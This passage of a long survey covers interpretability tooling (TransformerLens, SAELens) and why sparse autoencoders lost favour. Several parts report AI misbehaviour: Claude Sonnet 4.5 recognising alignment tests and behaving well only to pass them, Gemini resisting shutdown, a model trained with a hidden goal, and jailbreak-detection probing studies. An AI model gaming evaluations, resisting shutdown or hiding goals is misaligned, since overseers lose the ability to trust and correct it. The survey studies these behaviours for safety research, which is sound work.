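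These are small sums for software that so many people use. At the rate Meyer requested, a year of his time would have cost $60,000. The funding still depended on a donor who knew the project well, and it covered only months at a time.

Meyer then needed to step back. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the next handover, to Jonah Larson, another software engineer who knew Meyer from an earlier job and had learned about the library from him. Larson began contributing in autumn 2025 and became the primary maintainer in February 2026, two months before the new version came out. Meyer stayed available to answer questions. Neither man came from interpretability research, so the project could continue without persuading a researcher to give up research to maintain it.

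### Version 3.0 and the bridge

Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, reversed the original design. The new TransformerBridge wraps Hugging Face's code for a model and leaves that code in place. For each architecture, someone writes an adapter that records which parts of the Hugging Face model are the embedding, attention blocks, MLP blocks, and so on. The bridge attaches hook points with standard names to those parts. One adapter can cover every model with the same architecture.

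The wrapper let researchers load many more models. Version 2 supported about 200, by Meyer's earlier count, while version 3.0 launched with about 9,000 models and 48 architectures, including some, such as Mamba, that aren't transformers.

The larger number counts supported models, which haven't necessarily been tested. According to commit notes in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, contributors wrote a batch of adapters with the AI model Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026. They checked several of these adapters on tiny versions of the models, and some matched Hugging Face's logits exactly. For MiniMax-M2, which has more than 100 billion parameters, the full-size models still need testing on larger hardware, according to the notes.

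Wrapping the original code removes most, but not all, chances for a model to diverge. The bridge still has to recompute the steps inside some attention layers to expose them. The same notes describe a bug in which the code read a flag controlling the rotation of position vectors but never applied it, which made the recomputed attention slightly wrong on certain models. The bridge also relies more on Hugging Face's software than its predecessor did, so contributors have to respond when that software changes. Supporting version 5 of Transformers required repairs to how the library decodes tokens and reads model settings.

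The bridge keeps Hugging Face's raw weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores the old defaults, including weight processing. Raw weights are the better choice for anyone using probes or SAEs trained elsewhere. But a researcher who replaces only the loading line in an old GPT-2 notebook will get different activations from before. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, this is the biggest change in behaviour.

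### Did the library survive, or its interface?

The maintainers have deprecated HookedTransformer and plan to remove it in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page. That would leave little of the original core. HookedTransformer is already getting less attention. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide warns that a fault in the test system has disabled its acceptance tests, so changes to its internals go in largely untested.

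The commands have lasted much better. `run_with_cache`, `run_with_hooks`, and the commands for converting text to tokens and generating text work as they did before. Hook names have changed, but the old ones still work as aliases. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and its new name, `blocks.0.hook_in`, both return the residual stream entering the first layer. Larson expects to keep the aliases throughout version 3, but says they take effort to maintain and may be removed in version 4.

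One reason to preserve the interface is that many people learned interpretability through it. Callum McDougall used TransformerLens in the interpretability exercises he wrote for ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. In a comment on Meyer's appeal, he called the library invaluable to the programme. Other software also depends on the old names. The quickstart example for interplens, a visual debugger from 2026, still imports HookedTransformer and will stop working with a future version of TransformerLens unless its developer updates it.

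When the maintainers replaced TransformerLens's core, the library kept its interface, package name, repository and many of its contributors. Users could upgrade and keep most of their code, which is a large part of what they need from a maintained library. Lucid's interface also outlived its code, through Lucent, but different people had to write Lucent and persuade users to switch.

### Use by later agendas

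The clearest example of TransformerLens carrying over to a newer method comes from the surge in SAE research. In spring 2024 contributors added a class for inserting SAEs into a running model, so researchers could replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and see what changed. Meyer removed the class from version 2.0 and directed its users to SAELens. Nanda had built the library's hooks for studying neurons and attention heads, but they worked with SAEs without any new theory.

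TransformerLens now also includes a JacobianLens class for a 2026 method that uses one matrix per layer to relate that layer's activations to a later layer's. The matrices come from adding up Jacobians, which describe how small changes in one activation affect another, over many prompts. Contributors wrote tests comparing the results with the logit lens, an older technique that applies a model's output matrix to its intermediate activations. They also made the class read files from the method's own reference package. The method's developers didn't need TransformerLens to create it, since they have their own package, but users can now combine the method with the library's other tools.

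The project's gallery of research lists *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which trained sparse probes on language models. The gallery's papers all date from 2023, so it is a poor record of recent use. It is also weaker evidence of adoption by people unconnected to Nanda than its length suggests, because he wrote or co-wrote five of the eight research entries.

In a 2025 comment on Meyer's appeal, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the package, though some may be left over from abandoned experiments. They included repositories from Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. depscope's *transformer-lens* listing showed 19,350 weekly downloads after version 3.1.0 came out. Neither figure is evidence that a particular probing, steering or auditing study from 2025 or 2026 needed the library,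 so the evidence that it carried over to those research areas is weaker than the evidence for SAEs.

In May 2024, when Meyer was merging dozens of contributions, TransformerLens had 954 GitHub stars, according to ecosyste.ms. That is less than a quarter of the number the short-lived Transformer Debugger received.

The amount of work TransformerLens saved depended on what a researcher wanted to measure. Studying circuits of attention heads requires access to activations inside a layer, which are awkward to reach with PyTorch alone. Many probes and steering vectors use only the residual stream between layers, which a competent programmer can read or change with a few lines of PyTorch. Developers also separately built other tools for accessing activations, including NNsight, nnterp and vLLM-Lens. Researchers in the later agendas could probably have managed without TransformerLens, but they would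 have had to write more code themselves and check it on every new model.

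## How sparse autoencoders lost favour, and with whom

Researchers could keep using TransformerLens as they moved between methods, but many other tools from 2023 and 2024 were built only because people expected SAEs to work well. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs usually lost. The best-known of these results came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs.

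### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of that team, published their results in 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were on the way to explaining models, they should already help with some task that people care about for reasons other than interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those that come with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals.

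They had reason to expect SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe reads every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples it learns from. A sparse probe reads only a few SAE latents. If those latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should pick up fewer accidental differences and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

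For training, the team took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. It added four jailbreaks to the harmful requests, including instructions to play a role. It also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the dangerous text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the final test set had 3,850.

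The probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fit them and handled new prompts of the same kind but, contrary to the team's prediction, did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

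The SAEs themselves might have been the problem. The team had originally trained these Gemma Scope SAEs on ordinary text, without any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation $x$. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe scored 0.048 lower with a Gemma Scope SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one, so the SAEs were losing information that the probe needed.

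SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its datasets, a benefit the scores don't reflect. Early in the project, a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes. The team investigated and found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. It removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe more reliable too.

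After these experiments, Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The team said it would keep using SAEs and might return to studying them, though people often retell the announcement as Google DeepMind quitting SAEs. The team didn't base the decision on this experiment alone, since harmful intent may be too vague a concept for a few latents to capture. Other groups had reported failures with SAEs in probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge.

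### The same comparison on 113 datasets

The broadest of these studies is by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. If $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training examples with each answer, latent $i$ gets the score

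$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} f_i(x) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} f_i(x)\right|$$

They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the highest scores and trained a linear probe on those.

With so many SAEs and probes to choose from, some would beat the ordinary methods by luck. The researchers therefore asked whether someone who already had five ordinary methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes. Let $B$ be the ordinary methods, $S$ the SAE probes, and $m^*$ the method that scores best on validation data. Then

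$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B \cup S)\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big)$$

where AUC is the same measure as AUROC. The gain can be negative, because a method that wins on validation data may do worse on the test.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected this, so they also tried harder conditions. Cutting the training set to as few as two examples gave SAE probes no meaningful average advantage, and neither did making one class as rare as 5%. The researchers also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe, when they flipped up to half the training labels and when they altered the test examples on eight tasks. The SAE probe was no better with flipped labels and was often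 worse on the altered examples.

In one of the altered tasks, a probe using eight latents had to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and then in sentences whose language the researchers had changed. One latent responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. An AI model ranked the latents by relevance, and keeping only the top one raised the score on the altered sentences by 0.024. Reading the latents helped the researchers repair this probe, but the ordinary probe hadn't needed the repair.

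The study also weakened the case for using SAEs to find faults in data. It confirmed that latents can expose misleading patterns in a dataset, but researchers can do about as well with a simpler check, in which they run an ordinary probe over a large body of text and read the passages it scores highest.

These two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Other evidence is mixed. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which was trying to detect deception, also found linear probes better than SAE probes. Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology when it used each latent's highest activation across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues matched that approach with an improved ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

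All of these tests start with a concept that somebody has already labelled. That favours ordinary probes, which learn directly from the labels. Researchers developed SAEs partly to find concepts nobody had thought to label. The probing results are therefore good evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but much weaker evidence against using them to look for new ones.

### Steering

SAEs also gave researchers a new way to steer a model by turning up a single latent, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of making a model bring up a chosen concept. Simple baselines, including just asking for the concept in the prompt, outperformed SAEs.

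Results on a benchmark like this depend on which latent the researchers pick for each concept. A latent that responds to text about bridges may have little influence on whether the model writes about bridges, so a label based on what activates it can be a poor guide to steering. In May 2026 Anthropic published a way to use latents' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer a model. Better selection could make SAEs more competitive, though it would add a step that a steering vector doesn't need.

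### Testing SAEs against random directions

A defender of SAEs could still argue that latents match the concepts a model really uses, even if this doesn't improve their results in probing and steering. Nobody can directly check whether they match in a language model, because its real concepts aren't known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations whose underlying concepts they knew.

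Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made from a weighted sum of about 20 directions out of a set of 3,200. The researchers trained four types of SAE and gave each one the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, neither of which is known in practice. In the more realistic version, the most common directions appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000.

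All four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. When the researchers made all the directions equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the others found almost none. An SAE can evidently rebuild an activation well from the wrong directions, but TopK's success means this flaw is avoidable.

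The Gemma Scope SAEs in both probing studies are JumpReLU SAEs, a type that did badly here. But Kantamneni and colleagues replicated their main findings on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs, so a better type might not have changed the probing results.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or tied closely to them. These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones on the usual benchmarks:

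| Measure | Normal SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated score for interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the restricted designs was only partly random. It let each dictionary direction move away from its random starting direction until the cosine of the angle between them fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction can have a component of 0.6 orthogonal to its starting direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so this leaves considerable room to learn.

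The experiment therefore discredits the benchmarks more than the latents. If an SAE that could hardly learn its directions scores 0.87 for interpretability, a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that a normal SAE found the model's concepts. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes a similar point about an earlier study, which found that SAEs seemed about as interpretable on untrained language models as on trained ones. Garriga-Alonso suspects that the automated labelling, in which an AI model describes each latent, is at fault, and expects it to improve as AI models write more specific descriptions.

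### The pivot of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team broadened its criticism from SAEs to its whole approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks.

The team blamed part of its slow progress on how it had measured SAEs in 2024. Researchers could compare two SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. New designs kept improving this trade-off, but no one could say what a somewhat smaller error would allow people to do. Researchers could therefore spend a long time improving the score without knowing whether SAEs were becoming more useful. The team felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little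 about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

The announcement's main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

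According to Google DeepMind, the best vector for steering a model's awareness of being tested came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Turner and colleagues had used much the same method with "Love" and "Hate" in 2023, before the SAE surge began. In 2024 the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer such an abstract concept.

This is only one case, and the announcement gives no score for the SAE alternative. The 8% is also uncertain, because the vector might have represented misbehaviour as well as being tested, which could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but says researchers should check for it. Even so, the example is more persuasive than a benchmark, since Anthropic had a real problem to solve before releasing a model and good reason to use whatever worked best.

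The new approach starts with the methods that take the least effort. To find out why Google's Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down, the team first read the model's written reasoning. It seemed to show confusion about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, Gemini complied every time, and they saw no need to examine the model's internals.

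### What SAEs were still good for

In the announcement, the team still described SAEs as "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", meaning that they can turn up things a researcher wasn't looking for. The team wrote that SAEs had shown that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that a related dictionary method had revealed that a model was planning ahead. The team recommends building a dataset to answer a question that a researcher can already state. Three weeks later Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of trained dictionaries.

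The team's other example of discovery was a study by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped, but the researchers also had the model's training data, which included a few obviously suspicious documents. Google DeepMind points out that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search through those documents.

Newer methods now compete for this role. Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same misaligned model using its natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text. These agents found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents with the baseline methods, and could do so without access to the training data. Anthropic presents the tool as a complement to existing techniques, but SAEs lose some of their remaining appeal if researchers can explore a model by reading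 text descriptions of its activations.

### The case for continuing

Garriga-Alonso thinks that giving up on SAEs is an overcorrection, because fully understanding language models requires finding the concepts they use, and SAEs are the best attempt so far at doing that. Garriga-Alonso concedes that SAEs still miss about a fifth of the variation in activations, and found them no help in research on networks small enough to analyse by hand. When researchers trace a circuit, they can work around the missing part by treating the SAE's error as an extra component. If that component matters for the behaviour they are studying, they know that the latents don't fully explain the behaviour.

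Four days after the team's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares understanding a network mechanistically to using a debugger instead of printing messages from a program and guessing what went wrong. He also argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on future systems.

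Gao's argument defends SAEs only indirectly, because its main evidence comes from a different approach, training new models with very few connections. The circuit published in 2022 for completing sentences like the John and Mary example had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in models built to be easy to interpret. Gao also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest tests of understanding.

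Nick Cammarata, who shares Gao's ambition, challenged SAEs more directly in October 2026. Cammarata had worked on both Microscope and Transformer Debugger and is now at the company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, the original reason for training SAEs. The paper returns to InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

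The essay also covers language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that knowing a neuron's main meaning guarantees a complete picture, because the neuron may do something else in combination with others. Cammarata calls the essay's argument a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers could study neurons directly and would have much less use for SAEs, even well-trained ones.

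### Who still used SAEs in 2026

By 2026 the disappointment had reached general readers. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* said that attempts to use such dictionaries for practical work had generally failed to beat simpler methods. Researchers were still publishing work with SAEs that year, including the studies of image generators and prompt search described earlier. In June, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced SAEs that average over a whole conversation turn, and in their report in Anthropic's updates they called SAEs "a valuable tool".

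There is less evidence of SAE use from the last months of the year. Anthropic's October update had one post, on improving the Jacobian lens, the one-matrix-per-layer method that TransformerLens had added. Anthropic may still have been using SAEs, since these updates cover only a few projects at a time.

Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities, though. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. SAEs were meant to find those components. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its writing and finding the causes of real incidents.

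Lindsey attributes the move largely to new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic also needed to explain incidents in which AI systems had attacked real computer systems. Google DeepMind had also cited rapid advances in AI, as well as disappointing progress in reverse-engineering models, but it considered the likely impact of the new approach its strongest argument. Both teams came to prioritise practical safety work over a complete account of a model's parts.

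SAEs therefore became just one tool among several. Researchers were still publishing work on them in 2026, including new designs. Other groups besides Google DeepMind contributed to the decline. Garriga-Alonso recounts that Lee Sharkey's group had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and started breaking down a model's weights instead of its activations. Anthropic later moved its focus away from breaking models into parts. No one has counted how many researchers still train SAEs, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

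## SAELens: a library tied to one method

SAELens is a Python library for training, sharing and running SAEs. Joseph Bloom, a former maintainer of TransformerLens, began it as personal research code in the winter of 2023–24. It is of little use to anyone who stops using SAEs, so the poor results of 2025 were a bigger threat to it than to TransformerLens. Even so, its developers were still adding SAEs for new models in mid-2026.

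### From research code to a package

In February 2024 Bloom released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream at each layer, each with 24,576 latents. Bloom explains in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) that SAEs had become cheap to train. A larger one had recently taken 20 hours and perhaps $10 of GPU time, while each of the new ones took about 3 hours. At that hourly price, all 12 would cost less than $20. Most researchers could afford the computing, so they mainly gained working code and tuned settings from the release.

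Bloom credited three tricks in particular: warming up the learning rate gradually, starting the decoder bias near the middle of the activations, and using ghost gradients, which push latents that never activate towards whatever the SAE is failing to rebuild. Within a day, a reader pointed out a bug in the ghost gradient code. After more tests, Bloom concluded that the SAEs were still good, but that the smaller dictionaries had helped reduce the number of dead latents and had hidden the bug.

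Bloom warned users that the codebase was "pretty crazy right now". David Chanin did much of the tidying, and Safety CLI's copy of the changelog lists his work on type checking, an installable package and automatic releases. An early package page for SAELens lists Bloom and Chanin as maintainers, and the current documentation also credits Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong. According to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), Chanin was leading development by January 2026. The library now belongs to Decode Research, the organisation that runs Neuronpedia.

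### A common format

To train an SAE on a language model, a user chooses the model, a hook point, a text dataset and the number of tokens, as SAELens' *Training SAEs* explains. The library runs the text through the model and collects the activations at that point, then shuffles them because neighbouring tokens from one document tend to have similar activations. For the GPT-2 small SAEs, Bloom kept activations from about 500,000 tokens in a buffer and refilled it whenever training had used half of them.

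The common file format is probably more valuable than the training code, because groups that train SAEs follow different conventions and a mismatch often produces no error message. Some SAEs subtract the decoder bias $b_d$ from an activation before encoding it, and others don't. Since

$$W_e(x - b_d) + b_e = W_e x + b_e - W_e b_d$$

code that forgets the subtraction adds $W_e b_d$ to the latents' inputs on every token. Some latents will then switch on when they shouldn't, or stay off.

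Layer numbering can also cause errors. *olmo 3 7b think saes*, a set of SAEs for a reasoning model, takes the output of layer $L$ from entry $L+1$ of the list that Hugging Face's software returns, because entry 0 holds the vectors that enter the first layer. Using entry $L$ would give the SAE activations from the wrong layer. The SAEs were trained with separate code and then packaged for SAELens, which stores the hook point and other settings with the weights.

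People can write loaders that convert SAEs from other formats, and SAELens' maintainers ask them to contribute these loaders to the library. SAELens' *qwen3.5-27b* page lists SAEs that Alibaba made for all 64 layers of one of its Qwen models. The page gives each hook point's name in both TransformerLens and Hugging Face, so users don't have to translate between them.

### Taking an activation apart

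SAELens' *Usage Guide* includes a short example with Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "The capital of France is". The user loads an SAE for layer 12 by giving `SAE.from_pretrained` the name of a release and the ID of one SAE in it. An ordinary PyTorch hook copies layer 12's output, 2,304 numbers per token, while the model processes the prompt.

The `encode` method turns each token's vector into roughly 16,000 latent activations, nearly all of them zero. The user sorts the last token's latents and prints the ten strongest. This gives only index numbers and strengths, so the user still has to look up each latent on Neuronpedia or read the texts that activate it. The `decode` method rebuilds each token's vector from its latents.

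The guide measures the error as the average squared difference from the original, but that number is hard to judge alone, because activations are larger in some layers than in others. Researchers often report the share of variance explained instead:

$$\mathrm{VE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $t$ indexes tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, one that always returns the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Bloom's SAEs explained 99% of the variance at the first layer and 91% to 93% at the last five.

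The score can depend heavily on the test text. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it*, Tawfeek (2026) examined three SAEs that Decode trained for Google's Gemma 4 E4B. An earlier check on seven short texts gave scores of 0.87 to 0.89, but on long documents the layer 7 SAE scored only 0.194. 0.1% of the tokens produced 88% of its squared error, and without them it scored 0.90. A check on a few clean sentences can easily miss such tokens.

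SAELens can also run a model with an SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, and the resulting increase in loss is another measure of the SAE's error. GPT-2 small normally has a loss of about 3.3, which rose to 3.32 with Bloom's SAE at the first layer and 3.57 with the one at the last. The last-layer increase of 0.27 means the model gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability, on a geometric average.

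To edit one latent without this damage, a user can tell SAELens to add the error back in. If $f$ is the original list of latents and $f'$ is the edited list, the model receives

$$h' = \underbrace{W_d f' + b_d}_{\text{edited reconstruction}} + \underbrace{x - (W_d f + b_d)}_{\text{original error}} = x + W_d(f' - f)$$

With no edit, $f' = f$ and the model behaves normally. Setting latent $i$ to zero subtracts its contribution, $f_i$ times its direction, and leaves the rest of that layer's activation unchanged. Any change in the output is then due to the edit, though the experiment gives no information about concepts the SAE missed.

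The maintainers warn users not to let TransformerLens process a model's weights when loading it, because most SAEs were trained on raw activations and the processing described earlier can break them.

### What version 6 changed

Chanin and the other developers released the first test version of SAELens 6 on 26 April 2025, according to piwheels. That was a month after Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was deprioritising SAE research. The final version followed on 14 July.

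Researchers had invented several types of SAE since 2024, and SAELens had accumulated settings for all of them. TopK SAEs, for example, keep a fixed number of latents active, while JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold. Version 6 gave each type its own class and settings. The developers also separated SAE training from the code that runs language models, so that people could train SAEs on vision models too.

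They also removed many old settings. SAELens' migration guide lists ghost gradients and the choice of starting decoder bias among them, two of the three tricks Bloom had recommended 17 months earlier. The developers of a library for a young method have to keep replacing the training advice built into it, even when the underlying software hasn't changed.

According to the migration guide, most users will load existing SAEs instead of training their own. Those users don't need TransformerLens, because a SAELens SAE is a standard PyTorch module that accepts any activation of the right size. The usage guide has examples with Hugging Face's software and with NNsight.

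SAELens still depends more heavily on TransformerLens for splicing SAEs into models. For GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the guide recommends a class built on HookedTransformer, which TransformerLens' maintainers plan to remove. SAELens has a replacement class based on the newer TransformerBridge, but the guide labels it as beta. Someone will have to finish the switch to TransformerBridge for splicing to keep working with future versions of TransformerLens.

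People who only want to train SAEs can use simpler libraries, such as EleutherAI's Sparsify, which concentrates on TopK-style SAEs and has few settings. Sparsify computes activations during training, so they take up no disk space even when the dataset is very large. SAELens can save activations and reuse them, which is faster for testing many settings on one model. The developer of *gemma-loupe* used Sparsify to train an SAE for each of the 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B.

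### Activity after March 2025

SAELens had reached version 6.20.1 by 28 October 2025, according to its release notes. New versions come out often because the project publishes them automatically, and even a small fix can trigger one. Three came out on 10 October, one of which corrected a setting in the tutorial notebooks. Other releases added larger features, including support for several new types of SAE.

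Work continued through the following summer, and in July 2026 Neuronpedia reported a rise in contributions to SAELens. It thanked four community members, along with Chanin for keeping up with fixes and updates. Four is a modest number, and without earlier totals it is hard to know how large the rise was. Still, Lucent and Transformer Debugger had no comparable help after their developers stopped.

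The other sign of life was a batch of 14 SAEs for recent models, which Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced in June. The announcement labels the batch with the names of Chanin and Decode, but other people trained more than half of it. Neuronpedia's list of releases and Lin and Chanin's post from May credit the makers:

| Models | Who made the SAEs | Was SAELens the training software? |
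|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B | Chanin | Very likely for E4B, which comes with a training file of the kind SAELens uses; probably for the others |
| Olmo 3 7B | Chanin | Probably; Decode's Olmo 3 page lists SAELens as its library |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B and 4B | Chanin | Probably, given Chanin's other releases |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B | Adam Karvonen | Probably not |
| Olmo 3 32B | Bartosz Cywiński | Probably not |
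| Qwen 3.5 2B, 9B and 27B | Alibaba | Unknown |

The evidence about Karvonen's SAEs is indirect. The developer of *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* used another library, dictionary_learning, to follow Karvonen's recipe, and Cywiński's files follow the same naming pattern as Karvonen's. Labels like the one on Decode Research's *olmo-3-saes* are also weak evidence about training, because they give the software for loading the weights. Google's release page for its newest SAEs, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, has the same label.

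SAELens was therefore probably the training software for six of the 14. Chanin also added loading support for the eight made by other people. Several other tools can train SAEs, but the shared loader becomes more useful as more groups publish SAEs, even if those groups use other training software.

Much of this activity depends on Chanin, who develops the library, trained those six SAEs and writes for the newsletter that announced them. Decode runs both SAELens and Neuronpedia, so Neuronpedia's heavy use of the library is partly an organisation using its own tool. Alibaba's and Google's SAEs and Tawfeek's project are better evidence of interest elsewhere.

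Tawfeek found that Decode's Gemma 4 E4B SAEs failed completely on the chat version of the model. At layer 7 the variance explained was about −1,008, so the squared error was roughly a thousand times the variation in the activations. Training each SAE on about 25 million more tokens raised the variance explained to between 0.81 and 0.87 at all three layers. The original training had used a billion tokens, so starting from Decode's weights probably saved a lot of computing, though Tawfeek didn't train an SAE from scratch for comparison.

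### Benchmarks for SAEs

As part of the same surge, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others built *SAEBench*, which scores SAEs on several tasks, such as probing with a few latents and removing misleading associations from a classifier. One test looks for absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the SAE has a separate latent for snakes.

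SAEBench compared five newer types of SAE designed mainly to improve reconstruction, and their scores were often hard to tell apart. This result supports Google DeepMind's complaint about the focus on reconstruction, and it gave developers other problems to work on. The six SAEs that Chanin trained for the June batch are all Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries. In the Gemma 4 E4B set, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so do the first 16,384. Chanin hopes this design will reduce absorption.

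SAEBench ranks SAEs against each other, which can't show whether people should use them at all. The comparisons that most weakened the case for SAEs tested them against ordinary probes and prompts. SAEBench also relies partly on automated interpretability and sparse probing, and Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs nearly matched normal ones on these kinds of test.

Synthetic data avoids part of this problem because the right answer is known. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) introduced SynthSAEBench-16k, which was built with SAELens. It has about 16,000 artificial concepts with known directions, five times as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. Chanin arranged them to resemble the concepts in a real model. The first results covered five types of SAE.

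Chanin also told Claude to improve an SAE's score on the benchmark and left it working overnight. The F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of its concept's occurrences that it detects, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. An improved design may do less well on a real language model, whose concepts might not resemble the artificial ones. But because the benchmark has known answers, Claude could try many designs without waiting for a person to judge the latents.

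SynthSAEBench could outlast SAEs more easily than SAELens' training code, since researchers could use the benchmark to test any method meant to recover concepts as directions. So far, its published results cover only SAEs.

### Use outside SAE research

By the definition used for the other tools, SAELens has persisted but hasn't carried over. The new releases, the June batch and both benchmarks all serve people who train or study SAEs. Enough researchers still want SAEs to keep the library going, and it hasn't been stranded, but nothing here shows that people with other aims need it.

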